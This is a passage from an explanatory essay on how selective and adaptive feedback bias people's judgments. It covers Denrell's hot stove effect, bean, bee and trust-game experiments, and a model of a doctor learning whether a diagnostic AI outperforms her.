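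The size of the bias also depends on the cutoff. It is greatest when the cutoff equals the option's true value, as in Denrell's example. If the cutoff were one standard deviation away, the bias would shrink to −0.052, because luck in the first two trials would less often determine what the learner did next. Adaptive sampling therefore biases users most against a tool that is about as good as their standard for keeping it. Luck seldom makes users drop a tool far above that standard or keep one far below it.

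### More tries after good results, or after bad ones

Denrell's Theorem 1 applies to a learner who makes some initial trials and then at least one more. It shows that, for any distribution of outcomes, the learner will on average underestimate the true mean if a better start leads to more trials, and overestimate it if a better start leads to fewer.

The proof is short. Let w be the weight of the first trials in the final average, which is k divided by the total number of trials. The later trials have an expected value of u whatever came before, so given the first average, the final average is expected to be:

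u + w × (first average − u)

If the learner tries more after a good start, w is smaller when the first average is high than when it is low, so the second term is negative when averaged over all possible starts. If she tries more after a bad start, w is larger when the first average is high, and the term is positive. With Denrell's numbers reversed, so that a good start leads to one more trial and a bad start to ten, the bias is +0.141.

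When a user checks a tool less after good answers than after errors, her early successes keep most of their weight, while later checks dilute her early failures. Whether she ends up too pessimistic or too optimistic can therefore depend on how she responds to bad results. Denrell proves similar results for learners who give extra weight to recent outcomes. He also shows that if the distribution of outcomes is symmetric with a single peak, most learners err in the same direction as the average.

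Statisticians have found the same thing in data from clinical trials and website experiments, where researchers often assign more patients or visitors to whichever option is doing well. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the average for every option will then tend to be below or equal to its true mean. The proof assumes that a higher average never makes researchers less likely to pick an option, all else being equal, and that when they don't pick an option, its exact results don't affect which of the others they pick.

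Their simplest example can be applied to a person comparing two chatbots. She asks each one question, then puts a third to whichever did better, or to the first chatbot if they tied. If each chatbot is right 70 percent of the time, the expected share of correct answers she sees is 62.7 percent for the first and 66.9 percent for the second. Both are below the true 70 percent, even though she has asked only three questions and favoured whichever chatbot did better.

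However, if she tells a friend only about the chatbot that is ahead after those three questions, the average she reports will be about 88 percent in expectation. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that choosing which option to report because it did well pushes the reported average up, as does stopping the data collection at a high point. The result of Nie and colleagues therefore does not guarantee that averages are too low. A user may underrate the tools she dropped and overrate her favourite.

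### Would a rational learner avoid the bias?

One could object that these learners are making a statistical mistake. A person should be much less sure of an average of three results than of an average of twelve, but a learner who simply averages trusts both equally. A Bayesian learner avoids this mistake by starting with a prior, her view of how good such tools generally are, and moving away from it only as far as the evidence justifies.

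In the three-try example, suppose 2,000 users know that half of all AI tools are right 70 percent of the time and half are right 30 percent, and that 1,000 users happen to get each kind. Before trying a tool, each user expects an accuracy of 50 percent. As before, they quit unless at least two of three tries succeed. A Bayesian user who has seen one success in three puts the chance that she has a good tool at 30 percent, so she expects an accuracy of 42 percent. One who has seen no successes expects 33 percent. These estimates are much more sensible than the raw success rates of a third and zero.

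Once those who stay have learned the truth, the average belief across the 2,000 users is exactly 50 percent, which is correct. But 1,216 users (61 percent) believe their tool is below average, although only half of all users have a bad one. They are the 1,000 who quit and the 216 who stayed with a bad tool long enough to find out.

Denrell proves that the average belief of Bayesian learners equals the prior mean, however they decide how much to sample. If a rational learner could predict that her next results would raise her estimate, she would already have raised it. So she can't expect her belief to move in either direction, however many more samples she plans to take. He also proves that when the prior and the outcomes are normally distributed, and good first impressions lead to larger samples, most learners end up below the prior mean.

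In his simulations, learners again took two samples, then either ten more or one more. When the noise in each result had the same variance as the prior, 53.4 percent of learners ended below the prior mean. With five times as much noise, 57.7 percent did. The average can still be right because the pessimists, though more numerous, have little evidence and stay close to the prior, while the optimists have more evidence and some of them move far above it.

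This answers part of the objection. Rational updating removes the bias from the average over all tools and all users, but if a survey asked people whether their AI tool was better or worse than average, too many would still say "worse". Rational users can also still be wrong about particular tools. In the example, the 216 Bayesian users who quit the good tool think its accuracy is 41 percent, not 29, but it is actually 70 percent.

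### Why it can make sense to quit

A user could avoid the problem by never quitting, but that would often be foolish. Economists and statisticians study this choice as the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull can earn money and gives information about that machine only. To learn more about the machine that looks worse, the gambler has to give up the higher winnings she expects from the other.

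Suppose one of the Bayesian users has had one success in three tries with the tool, and that she gets 50 percent of such tasks right on her own. She expects the tool to get 42 percent right, so using it on the next task lowers her chance of success by 8 percentage points. But she may discover that the tool is good, which would raise her chance by 20 points on every later task. If she cares only about the total number she gets right, her best plan is to stop using the tool if six or fewer tasks remain and to try it again if seven or more do.

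A user with thousands of tasks ahead should be much more patient, but if she cares even slightly less about distant tasks than about today's, she should still give up after enough failures. If she gives up once failures outnumber successes by five, the probability that she eventually abandons a tool that is right 70 percent of the time is (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4 percent. If she gives up at three, the probability is 7.9 percent. However patient she is, there is some chance that she will make the right decision at every step and still permanently abandon a good tool.

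Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this reasoning to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. The seller learns how well a price works only by charging it, and every experiment risks lost profit. Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy may still never learn the true demand, and can settle permanently on the worse price. Two equally competent sellers in identical markets could end up charging different prices because their first customers differed. Denrell (2007) similarly showed that a person who is indifferent to risk and follows an optimal learning policy may still come to prefer a sure thing to a variable option that is just as good on average.

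So a user can wrongly believe that an AI tool is useless without having reasoned badly. She may have had bad luck and then stopped at a sensible point. Distinguishing this from prejudice or carelessness would require knowing how many times she tried the tool, what results she got, and how much time and effort further trials would have taken. Her decision to quit may also become outdated. The bandit calculation above assumes that the tool stays the same, but a user who was right to give up on one version has learned little about its successor.

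## Experiments that hide or show the outcomes of rejected options

To measure how much missing outcomes contribute to a wrong belief, researchers give two groups the same task. One group sees the outcomes of only the options it accepts, and the other sees every outcome. If the groups end up with different beliefs, the hidden outcomes are responsible. Psychologists have made this comparison with imaginary beans, cartoon bees and videos of strangers.

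### Learning which beans are good

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, had 88 students play a computer game called BeanFest. Players started with 100 units of energy and lost one every turn. Each turn, a bean appeared, and the player either ate it or left it. Eating a good bean added 10 units, and eating a bad one took away 10. Players who left a bean did not find out what it would have done. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, and the researchers chose them so that no simple rule, such as "speckled beans are bad", would work.

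Each of 36 beans appeared three times. The students then sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They classified 77 percent of the bad beans correctly but only 61 percent of the good ones.

During the game, players had kept eating good beans at about the same rate but had eaten fewer and fewer bad ones. As with the hot stove effect, players could learn whether a bean was good only by eating it, so they discovered when they had mistaken a bad bean for a good one but not the reverse. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues explored the same explanation by training a small neural network to tell good inputs from bad.

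Players might instead have learned the bad beans better because they paid more attention to them, as many psychologists believe people do with bad events. If so, they should also learn the bad beans better when they see every outcome. Fazio and colleagues tested this with another 208 students and a version of the game that used points instead of energy. Some players saw a bean's effect only if they accepted it, while others also saw the effects of the beans they rejected. The first group again did much better on bad beans than on good ones, but the second group showed no such difference. The results were the same whether the instructions were about winning points or about not losing them.

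The two groups did not differ reliably in how well they learned overall. Across all players, the correlation between a bean's real value and the player's answer averaged 0.41. Selective feedback therefore mainly affected which mistakes players made, making them more likely to reject good beans. A researcher who measured only overall accuracy could have concluded that selective feedback did no harm.

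If missing outcomes cause the tilt, players who take more chances should show less of it. In a third experiment, with 130 students, one group solved mazes in which an animal had to reach food, and played a game about gaining points. The other group solved mazes in which the animal had to escape a predator, and played a game about avoiding losses. The first group accepted 69 percent of the beans and the second 56 percent, and the first group's answers were less tilted. Once the researchers allowed for how many beans each player had accepted, the groups no longer differed in tilt.

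In a fourth experiment, with 137 students, the researchers changed the stakes instead. Players accepted 73 percent of the beans when good ones earned 10 points and bad ones lost 2, but 63 percent when good ones earned 2 and bad ones lost 10. Their answers were also more tilted in the second case. Smaller penalties for mistakes and a bolder mood both reduced the problem, but only full feedback eliminated it.

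However, full feedback did not reduce the students' pessimism about beans they had never seen before. In the first experiment, when a new bean was equally similar to the good and bad beans they knew, they called it bad about 61 percent of the time. This bias was just as strong among students who had seen every outcome, so something other than selective feedback must have contributed to it.

### Avoiding a whole class of good options

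A learning trap is a lasting mistake that comes from how people learn, for example when they stop trying the thing that would correct them. Rich and Gureckis simulated a trap in which a learner attends to one feature and avoids everything that has it. They also tested 101 people recruited online.

The participants played beekeepers who met 16 varieties of cartoon bee, which differed in legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. The 4 dangerous varieties were those with a particular combination of two of these features. Harvesting honey from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10. Everyone made 64 choices. One group learned whether a hive was dangerous only by harvesting from it, while the other also learned this about the hives it avoided.

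Suppose two-legged bees with stripes are dangerous, and a player decides to avoid all two-legged bees. She will avoid 8 varieties, 4 of them friendly. She never gets stung, so the rule seems to work perfectly. But for every 16 hives she earns 16 cents, when she could have earned 24.

Many participants drifted towards rules like this one. In a final test without feedback, the group that had seen every outcome made the right choice 81.5 percent of the time, against 71.5 percent for the selective-feedback group. Rich and Gureckis also measured how closely each person's choices fitted a rule based on one feature. A player using the correct rule would score 0.75, and a player who looked at a single feature would score 1. The full-feedback group averaged 0.74 and the selective-feedback group 0.83, so the selective-feedback group had learned the wrong rule more often, rather than merely guessing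 more. Earnings in the test did not differ significantly between the groups, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested from nearly every hive and were stung.

In the simulations, paying attention to only a few features helped learners that saw every outcome and hurt only those whose feedback depended on their choices. Rich and Gureckis therefore looked for ways to keep attention from narrowing too soon. One was to give every variety a distinctive mark, so that the learner would treat it as an individual. Another was to hide a randomly chosen feature on a quarter of the trials, which would force the learner to consider the others.

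Both remedies were tested in simulation, not on people. After 64 trials, the distinctive marks helped only slightly, and hiding features made performance worse. After 320 trials, the learner with distinctive marks did nearly as well as one with full feedback, and hiding features helped somewhat. A person would have to persist for a long time to benefit from either.

In these games, a given bean or bee always has the same effect, so bad luck misleads nobody. Rich and Gureckis wrote in 2015 that the hot stove effect had proved surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory with a single option whose results vary by chance. In 2024, Denrell described the experimental support for the effect as good, and also cited finance research that used field data to explain how much risk executives take.

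### Underestimating strangers

Unlike participants in BeanFest, who start with no opinions about the beans, people already have opinions about strangers. They seldom find out that someone they refused to trust was honest, and Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, asked whether this selective feedback helps keep people's opinions of strangers too low.

The experimenters used a trust game, in which one player can keep a sum of money or hand it to a stranger. If she hands it over, the experimenters multiply it, and the stranger can return half of the larger sum or keep everything. According to *The Trust Gap*, Jeremy Dean's article about the experiment, the 120 participants each had €7.50, which would grow to €30 if handed over, and watched short videos of 56 strangers before deciding whom to trust. On average, they thought 52 percent of the strangers would share the money,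 but 80 percent would.

That error made trusting a stranger look barely worthwhile. A stranger who shares returns €15, so if 52 percent of strangers share, a player can expect to get back €7.80, hardly more than the €7.50 she would have kept. If 80 percent share, she can expect €12. Paying participants to make accurate estimates did not remove the error.

*Trust as a personal resource*, a later chapter by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes how the feedback differed. One group never learned what the strangers had decided, a second learned only about the strangers it had trusted, and a third learned about every stranger. Participants estimated the share of trustworthy people before and after watching the videos. The first two groups did not notice that they had been too sceptical.

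Dean's figures suggest that the bias shrank in the group that saw every decision, although the chapter reports that it vanished. The group's estimate rose to 71 percent, still nine points below the true figure, and its members handed over their money about 70 percent of the time.

The participants were already cynical when they arrived, so the experiment shows that selective feedback can preserve an error, but not that it caused their cynicism. BeanFest is better evidence that selective feedback can create errors, because all the players' beliefs about the beans came from the game.

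Researchers have repeatedly found this underestimate. According to Fetchenhauer and colleagues, about 75 percent of people in such games prove trustworthy, and others underestimate them by roughly 20 to 30 percent. They report this among students, older people and children aged eight to ten, and in all 51 sets of results from seminars with senior managers of an international bank. These studies confirm that people are too cynical in the game, but they don't repeat the comparison between kinds of feedback, which would show why.

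### Filling in the missing outcomes

Oddly, the second group in the trust experiment did not become less cynical, even though its members saw what the strangers they trusted did. Suppose one member trusted 28 of the 56 strangers and chose no better than chance. About 22 of the 28 would have shared the money, so an estimate based on those 28 would have been about 80 percent, which was correct. To remain cynical, she must have thought that the 28 she did not trust were less likely to share.

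Constructivist coding would explain this. It means filling in an unseen outcome with the expected one and remembering it as if it had happened. For example, an employer turns down an applicant because she expects him to fail. She never sees him work, but she remembers him as having failed. When a similar applicant comes along, she treats that memory as evidence against him, turns him down also without seeing him work, and remembers a second failure.

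A person could also ignore unseen cases. The two habits lead to opposite mistakes about the base rate. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 50 of them would do it well. An employer with some skill at choosing hires 40, of whom 30 succeed, and rejects 60, of whom 20 would have succeeded.

| How she treats the rejected applicants | Successes she counts | Cases she counts | Her estimate of the base rate |
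|---|---|---|---|
| She learns the truth about them | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| She ignores them | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| She remembers them as failures | 30 | 100 | 30% |

In general, if S is the share of cases she accepts, H the success rate among them and M the share of rejected cases that would have succeeded, the true base rate is:

B = S × H + (1 − S) × M

Someone who ignores the rejected cases estimates the base rate at H, which is too high by (1 − S) × (H − M). This error depends on her skill at choosing, and if she has none, H equals M and her estimate is right. Someone who remembers all the rejected cases as failures estimates the base rate at S × H, which is too low by (1 − S) × M unless every rejected case really would have failed. If the employer had no skill, she would see 20 of her 40 hires succeed. She would correctly estimate the base rate at 50 percent if she ignored the rejected applicants,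 but at 20 percent if she remembered them all as failures.

Invented failures also make a belief harder to change. Suppose a user has followed four of an AI tool's suggestions on tax questions, and only one was good. She ignores the next 20, then follows one more, which turns out well. If she counts only the outcomes she saw, the tool has been right two times out of five, and her estimate rises from 25 to 40 percent. If she also remembers the 20 she ignored as failures, the tool has been right two times out of 25, or 8 percent, and she sees the latest good suggestion as luck.

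The bee experiment gives some further support to this account. On average, people with full feedback estimated that 28.2 percent of the hives had been dangerous, and people with selective feedback estimated 35.8 percent. The true figure was 25 percent. If people with selective feedback had ignored the hives they avoided, they should have guessed too low, because the hives they harvested were mostly safe. A player who avoided all two-legged bees and assumed they were all dangerous would have said 50 percent. But the difference between the groups was only marginally significant, and people may fill in some missing outcomes and ignore others.

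Psychologists have tested more directly what people remember when they get no feedback. In *Experience and Pseudo-Experience* (2002), Olsson and Juslin asked whether people store examples in memory even when nobody tells them which category the examples belong to. In *Constructivist Coding* (2007), Elwin, Juslin and colleagues compared learning from selective and complete feedback. They found that participants partly reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task in general, rather than storing only the outcomes they had observed. Rich and Gureckis cite a 2010 paper by Henriksson, Elwin and Juslin for the idea that people store the outcome they expected when none arrives, and predict that this would make learning traps worse, since the learner would keep collecting imaginary evidence for the rule that trapped her.

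### When selective feedback does little damage

Elwin and colleagues also reported that selective feedback did not impair performance, contrary to what many researchers had feared. Filling in may be part of the reason. An employer who remembers only the people she hired remembers mostly successes, and could come to think that nearly any applicant would succeed. Filling in failures for the people she rejected counters that impression. In the example, 40 of the 60 rejected applicants would have failed, so two-thirds of the failures she filled in were correct. Her estimate of the base rate was 20 points too low, but it would have been 25 points too high if she had ignored the rejected applicants.

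Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, varied the base rate (20, 50 or 80 percent) as well as the feedback. Participants judged cases from several clues, much as an employer judges applicants. Some got feedback on every case, and others only after a positive decision. Full feedback gave the best results, but its advantage was small after 300 trials.

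When the base rate was 50 or 80 percent, people who got feedback only after positive decisions consistently made fewer of them than people who got full feedback. When it was 20 percent, the two groups reached about the same rate of positive decisions, but the group with selective feedback took longer. Stewart and colleagues consider this partial support for constructivist coding.

Simple arithmetic suggests why the base rate might matter. Suppose that someone's decisions have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes and that she accepts as many cases as would succeed. At a base rate of 20 percent, 10 percent of the cases she rejects would have succeeded, so she is nearly always right if she remembers them all as failures. At a base rate of 80 percent, 40 percent of the cases she rejects would have succeeded. If she still remembers them all as failures, she is often wrong, and the failures she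 remembers would seem to her a good reason to be stricter.

Stewart and colleagues ran simulations suggesting that overconfidence in decisions that received no feedback may also have contributed to their results. A person who is sure she was right to reject a case will readily record it as a failure. Constructivist coding and overconfidence would then reinforce each other, though the simulations show only that this is possible.

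In other tasks, hidden outcomes reduce accuracy without making people more pessimistic. *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* compared choices made to win rewards with choices made to avoid punishments. People learned equally well from both. They chose better when they also saw the outcome of the option they had rejected, and the improvement was similar for rewards and punishments. One possible reason for the lack of added pessimism is that a person choosing between two options always learns something about one of them, whereas a BeanFest player who leaves a bean learns nothing.

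### Must people be blind to the selection?

In 2011, Le Mens and Denrell argued that people can end up with biased judgments even if they know how their sample came about and draw the right conclusions from it. In their view, explanations based on missing outcomes don't need to assume, as they often do, that people are naive, meaning that they reason well enough from what they see but forget that it is a selected sample. If naivety were the whole problem, a reminder might solve it.

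Knowing about the selection should make the employer with 40 hires less certain, but she still can't work out the base rate. It could be anything from 30 percent, if everyone she rejected would have failed, to 90 percent, if they would all have succeeded.

Participants in these experiments seemed to know that they were missing information. When a BeanFest player in the selective group rejected a bean, the line on the screen for its effect stayed blank. The beekeepers with selective feedback seem to have planned for the problem. In the first 16 trials, they harvested more often than the group with full feedback, which suggests that they wanted the information. But by the last 16, they were avoiding more of the good hives.

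Naivety about the sample would sometimes have improved people's judgment. If participants in the trust game had forgotten that they chose whom to trust, and had taken the strangers they saw as typical, they would have become much less cynical. Those who stayed cynical apparently adjusted for the people they had not trusted, but in the wrong direction, perhaps because they thought they could tell who was honest. If so, they were naive about their own skill rather than the sample. The result can therefore support both critics and defenders of the naivety assumption, depending on what they think people are naive about.

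Whether rational learners count as biased also depends on what their beliefs are compared with. Denrell's Bayesian learners are right on average over all options, but they can be far off about a particular one even when no outcomes are hidden. In one of his examples, a learner expects options to be worth about zero, with a variance of 1, and each result has random noise with the same variance. After one result, she moves her estimate halfway from zero to that result. If the option is really worth 5, her estimate will be 2.5 on average, so she greatly underrates an exceptionally good option even though she has made the best use of her evidence.

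This may explain the nine points of cynicism that remained in the trust game after full feedback. Suppose a participant starts with an estimate of 52 percent and then sees 56 strangers, 80 percent of whom share the money. Her estimate will rise to 71 percent if she gives her earlier opinion about as much weight as another 27 strangers. That weight is not obviously unreasonable for an adult who has dealt with strangers all her life. Her earlier opinion would be harder to defend if she had formed it by counting as cheats the people she never trusted.

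The two accounts call for different remedies. A warning about missing outcomes could help someone who has forgotten about them, but it would probably do little for the BeanFest players, who could see the blank line every time they rejected a bean. Showing them what the rejected bean would have done removed their bias.

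## A model of an expert who learns about the machine only when acting

The players in BeanFest had to learn only about the beans, but a doctor who works with a diagnostic AI has to decide what to do about each patient while also working out how far to trust the AI. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, which appeared online in *Management Science* in May 2023, models both tasks. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that the doctor may hesitate forever about a machine that is better than she is, or become certain that a worse one is better, and they give the exact conditions for each failure.

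### The doctor, the machine and the biopsy

Patients arrive one after another, and each either has a disease or doesn't. The doctor examines each patient and makes her own reading, positive or negative. The machine gives a reading too, and she then decides whether to order a biopsy. Only a biopsy reveals whether the patient was ill.

The machine is one of two types, better than the doctor or worse. She doesn't know which type she has, but she knows how accurate each would be. Accuracy has two parts: sensitivity is the share of ill patients who get a positive reading, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who get a negative one. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. Suppose the figures are as follows:

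| | Sensitivity | Specificity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better machine | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Worse machine | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Doctor | 75% | 80% | 20% |

The doctor orders a biopsy when the chance of disease reaches a threshold, which depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary biopsy. She works out that chance from the prevalence of the disease and both readings, and she gives the machine's reading more weight the more she trusts the machine. When the readings disagree, she would follow the machine's if she knew she had the better machine, and her own if she knew she had the worse one.

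When she is unsure, her choice depends on her belief, meaning the probability she gives to having the better machine. Suppose the prevalence is 10 percent and she biopsies anyone whose chance of disease is at least 10 percent. The formulas in the appendix to *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* then give cutoffs of 38 and 60 percent for her belief. Below 38 percent, she follows her own reading alone. Above 60 percent, she follows the machine's reading alone. In between, she orders a biopsy if either reading is positive. The cutoffs are the same if the prevalence and the biopsy threshold are both 60 percent.

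### What one biopsy does to her belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. A belief of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and a belief of 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1. After each biopsy, the doctor takes the probability that the better machine would give that reading to a patient with that biopsy result, divides it by the same probability for the worse machine, and multiplies her odds by this ratio.

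| Biopsy result | Machine's reading | Her odds are multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Positive | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 |
| Disease | Negative | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |
| No disease | Positive | 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33 |
| No disease | Negative | 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 |

A doctor who follows the machine never sees the results in the second and fourth rows, so each biopsy either raises her odds by half or cuts them to a third.

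To find out where her belief is heading, it helps to take logarithms, because the multiplications then become additions. Among all patients, a share p × a are ill and flagged, where p is the prevalence and a is the sensitivity of the machine she actually has. Each of them adds log(1.5), or 0.405, to her log odds. A share (1 − p) × f are healthy and flagged, where f is the machine's false-alarm rate, and each of them adds log(1/3), or −1.099. The patients she doesn't biopsy add nothing. The average change per patient is therefore:

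p × a × log(sensitivity ratio) + (1 − p) × f × log(false-alarm ratio)

Both ratios divide the better machine's figure by the worse machine's. The better machine detects more disease, so the first term is positive. It also raises fewer false alarms, so the second is negative.

### Why rare disease counts against a good machine

In this example, one false alarm lowers the doctor's log odds 2.7 times as much as one detected case raises them. Her belief therefore rises on average only if detected cases outnumber false alarms by more than 2.7 to 1, or equivalently, if more than 73 percent of the flagged patients are ill. In effect, she judges the machine by whether its positive hit rate exceeds 73 percent. This threshold is the same whichever machine she has and however common the disease is, but the hit rate depends heavily on the base rate, as it did for the employers who judged software by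 their successful hires.

| Prevalence | Better machine's hit rate | Average change in log odds | Worse machine's hit rate | Average change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | −0.062 | 18% | −0.272 |
| 23% | 73% | 0 | 38% | −0.197 |
| 40% | 86% | +0.080 | 57% | −0.100 |
| 58% | 92% | +0.163 | 73% | 0 |
| 60% | 93% | +0.175 | 75% | +0.014 |

The critical prevalence, where the average change is zero, is about 23 percent for the better machine and 58 percent for the worse one. A doctor who follows the better machine loses faith in it when prevalence is below 23 percent, while one who follows the worse machine comes to believe in it when prevalence is above 58 percent.

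Among 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 10 percent, the better machine flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. The doctor biopsies all 180 and counts the 90 false alarms heavily against the machine. She gives it no credit for the 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared, because she didn't biopsy them. The worse machine would have cleared only 630. When disease is rare, most of the better machine's advantage comes from correctly clearing healthy patients, and she never sees those results.

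### Wavering about a better machine

The average change differs when the doctor relies on her own reading, because she sees all four kinds of result. The table shows how her belief changes in the two cases where learning goes wrong.

| Her belief | Whom she biopsies | Better machine, prevalence 10% | Worse machine, prevalence 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 38% | Patients she reads as positive | +0.038 | −0.152 |
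| 38% to 60% | Patients with either reading positive | −0.032 | −0.221 |
| Above 60% | Patients the machine flags | −0.062 | +0.014 |

With the better machine and a rare disease, the doctor's belief that the machine is better rises whenever she doubts it and falls whenever she trusts it, so she can't settle on either view. More generally, by Theorem 3, if the machine is better and the prevalence is above the better machine's critical value, the doctor becomes certain that it is better. Otherwise, her belief goes up and down forever.

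Over a long career, the rises and falls must cancel out, which is possible only if she relies on her own reading alone for between 46 and 62 percent of patients. Among 1,000 patients, her own reading finds 75 of the 100 cases and produces 180 false alarms, while the machine would find 90 cases and produce 90 false alarms. Her hesitation therefore leads to more missed cases and more false alarms, and ten more years of experience would not end it.

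The doctor in the model has no prejudice against machines and would follow this one if the results she saw supported it. Yet she overrules a good machine about half the time, and a colleague watching her might conclude that she disliked machines. In an announcement by ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, de Véricourt argued that such mistrust may not be the only reason people override algorithms.

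De Véricourt and Gurkan also prove what happens to doctors who never change their policy. Theorem 1 covers a doctor who always follows her own reading and only notes what the machine said. She always learns the truth, and in the example her belief that the machine is the better one would rise from 50 to 99 percent after about 120 patients. Theorem 2 covers a doctor who always obeys the machine. If the prevalence is below the critical value, she becomes certain that the better machine is the worse one. The freedom to overrule the machine protects a doctor from that mistake, because when she doubts the machine she goes back to her own reading and gets better evidence.

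### Becoming certain about a worse machine

Suppose the disease is common, with prevalence and threshold both at 60 percent, and the doctor has the worse machine. If her belief is below the upper cutoff, the evidence pushes it down towards the truth. But if it is above 60 percent, she biopsies only flagged patients. Three in four of them are ill, which is just over the pass mark, so her belief tends to rise further.

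According to Theorem 4, a doctor whose machine is worse than her own reading learns the truth if the prevalence is at or below that machine's critical value. Above it, she always ends up certain, but whether she is right depends on her starting belief and on luck. In the example, if a doctor starts out 90 percent sure that the machine is better, there is at least a one in five chance that her confidence never falls to the 60 percent cutoff. She then grows ever more confident that the machine is better. Among 1,000 patients, the machine misses 240 of the 600 cases and raises 120 false alarms, whereas her own reading would have missed 150 and raised 80.

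Her trust lasts because she no longer biopsies the patients whose illness the machine misses. The better machine always has the lower critical prevalence, so for any given pair of machines, the two failures cannot occur at the same prevalence. In the example, the doctor would learn the truth about either machine in a clinic where between 23 and 58 percent of patients are ill.

### Doctors who favour their own judgment or overreact to errors

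Real doctors may not weigh the two readings correctly. In one extension, the doctor works out the chance of disease separately from her own reading and from the machine's, then averages the two with a fixed weight on her own. Theorem 5 shows that the pattern of learning and failure still holds, with the same critical prevalences, because those don't depend on where the cutoffs lie.

The theorem holds only for weights that leave her willing to follow a machine she knows to be better and to overrule one she knows to be worse. At a prevalence of 60 percent, these weights lie between about 0.36 and 0.54. At 10 percent, no weight meets both conditions in this example. A doctor who gave both estimates equal weight at that prevalence would biopsy every patient with a positive reading from either source, whatever she believed about the machine. Her belief that the machine is better would fall and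 not recover, as in the middle row of the last table.

In another extension, the doctor overreacts to machine errors, counting each one she sees as if it were several. This does more damage, because Theorem 6 shows that if the multiple is large enough, she can reject a better machine for good. In the example, at a prevalence of 10 percent, the threshold is a multiple of about 2.26. She still wavers below it, but above it even the evidence she gathers while relying on her own reading counts against the machine, so her doubts never go away.

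Overreaction can also prevent learning that would otherwise have succeeded. At a prevalence of 30 percent, a doctor who counts errors correctly becomes certain of the better machine. If she counts each error as between 1.42 and 2.44 errors, she wavers instead, and if she counts it as more than 2.44, she rejects the machine permanently.

Giving errors extra weight can help when the machine is worse. At a prevalence of 60 percent, the machine's hit rate is so close to the pass mark that counting each error as 1.11 errors is enough to stop the doctor's belief from rising while she follows the machine. She then always finds out that it is worse. Real users often react strongly to AI errors, so this extension is directly relevant to why people give up on AI tools.

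### Machines that supplement the doctor

De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider two types of machine that should supplement the doctor's reading rather than replace it. One type might have a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 60 percent. It seldom misses disease but raises many false alarms, so its negative readings are more informative than its positive ones, and the doctor should biopsy only when both she and the machine read the patient as positive. The other type might have a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Its positive readings are more informative, so she should biopsy if either she or the machine reads the patient as positive.

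Every biopsy of a flagged patient makes the doctor more confident that her machine is the sensitive type. The odds she gives to that type rise by a factor of about 1.6 if the patient is ill, because the sensitive type catches more disease, and by a factor of 8 if the patient is healthy, because it raises more false alarms. Once she is confident enough, she biopsies only patients whom both she and the machine read as positive, and each result strengthens her belief.

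Theorem 7 shows that a doctor with the sensitive machine always identifies it. With these figures, a doctor with the specific machine is certain to end up wrong if the disease's prevalence is below about 4.6 percent, and may end up wrong if it is higher. If the prevalence and her threshold are both 3 percent, her mistake leads her to find about 14 of the 30 cases among 1,000 patients, when she could have found 27. She also orders far fewer unnecessary biopsies, but by her own threshold this doesn't make up for the missed cases.

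### What the unverified patients could have told her

The doctor in the model updates her belief about the machine only after a biopsy, but she could also learn from the patients she doesn't biopsy. At a prevalence of 10 percent, the better machine flags about 180 of every 1,000 patients and the worse one about 330, so she could tell them apart fairly quickly just by counting flags.

She could do better still by comparing the machine's readings with her own. She and the better machine would both clear about 651 patients in 1,000, while she and the worse machine would both clear 514. Each time both readings are negative, she should multiply her odds that the machine is the better one by 651/514, or 1.27, even though she will never learn whether the patient was healthy.

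By Proposition 1 in the appendix, a doctor who updates on the biopsy result where there is one, and on the pair of readings where there isn't, always reaches the truth. In the case where the first doctor wavered, the unverified patients add an average of 0.167 to the log odds of a doctor who follows the better machine. This raises the average total change from −0.062 to +0.105, so following the machine now increases her trust in it on average. In the case where the first doctor might become certain about a worse machine, the average change falls from +0.014 to −0.133.

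If a Bayesian learner counts everything she could have observed, including "no result", the evidence favours the true hypothesis on average. If she leaves out one kind of observation, this is no longer guaranteed. Both failures in the model therefore occur only when outcomes are missing and the doctor neglects what the unverified cases imply. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe the model as showing that a "(rational)" decision maker can fail to learn how good a machine is. The doctor decides rationally about each patient given her belief about the machine, but she does not form that belief rationally.

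The neglect has to be fairly severe to keep the doctor from learning the truth. Theorem 8 deals with a doctor who gives the unverified cases only part of their proper weight. With the better machine and a prevalence of 10 percent, she learns the truth if she gives them more than about 37 percent of that weight. With the worse machine and a prevalence of 60 percent, about 10 percent of the proper weight is enough.

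Constructivist coding, in which the doctor treats every patient she doesn't biopsy as healthy, would have mixed effects. If the disease is rare, she is nearly always right about these patients, and she credits the better machine for clearing them. Her log odds then rise by 0.144 per patient while she follows that machine, and she stops wavering. If the disease is common, she also credits the worse machine for clearing patients who are ill. At a prevalence of 60 percent, her log odds rise by 0.145 per patient while she follows the worse machine, about ten times as fast as when she ignored the unverified cases.

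### How much depends on the assumptions

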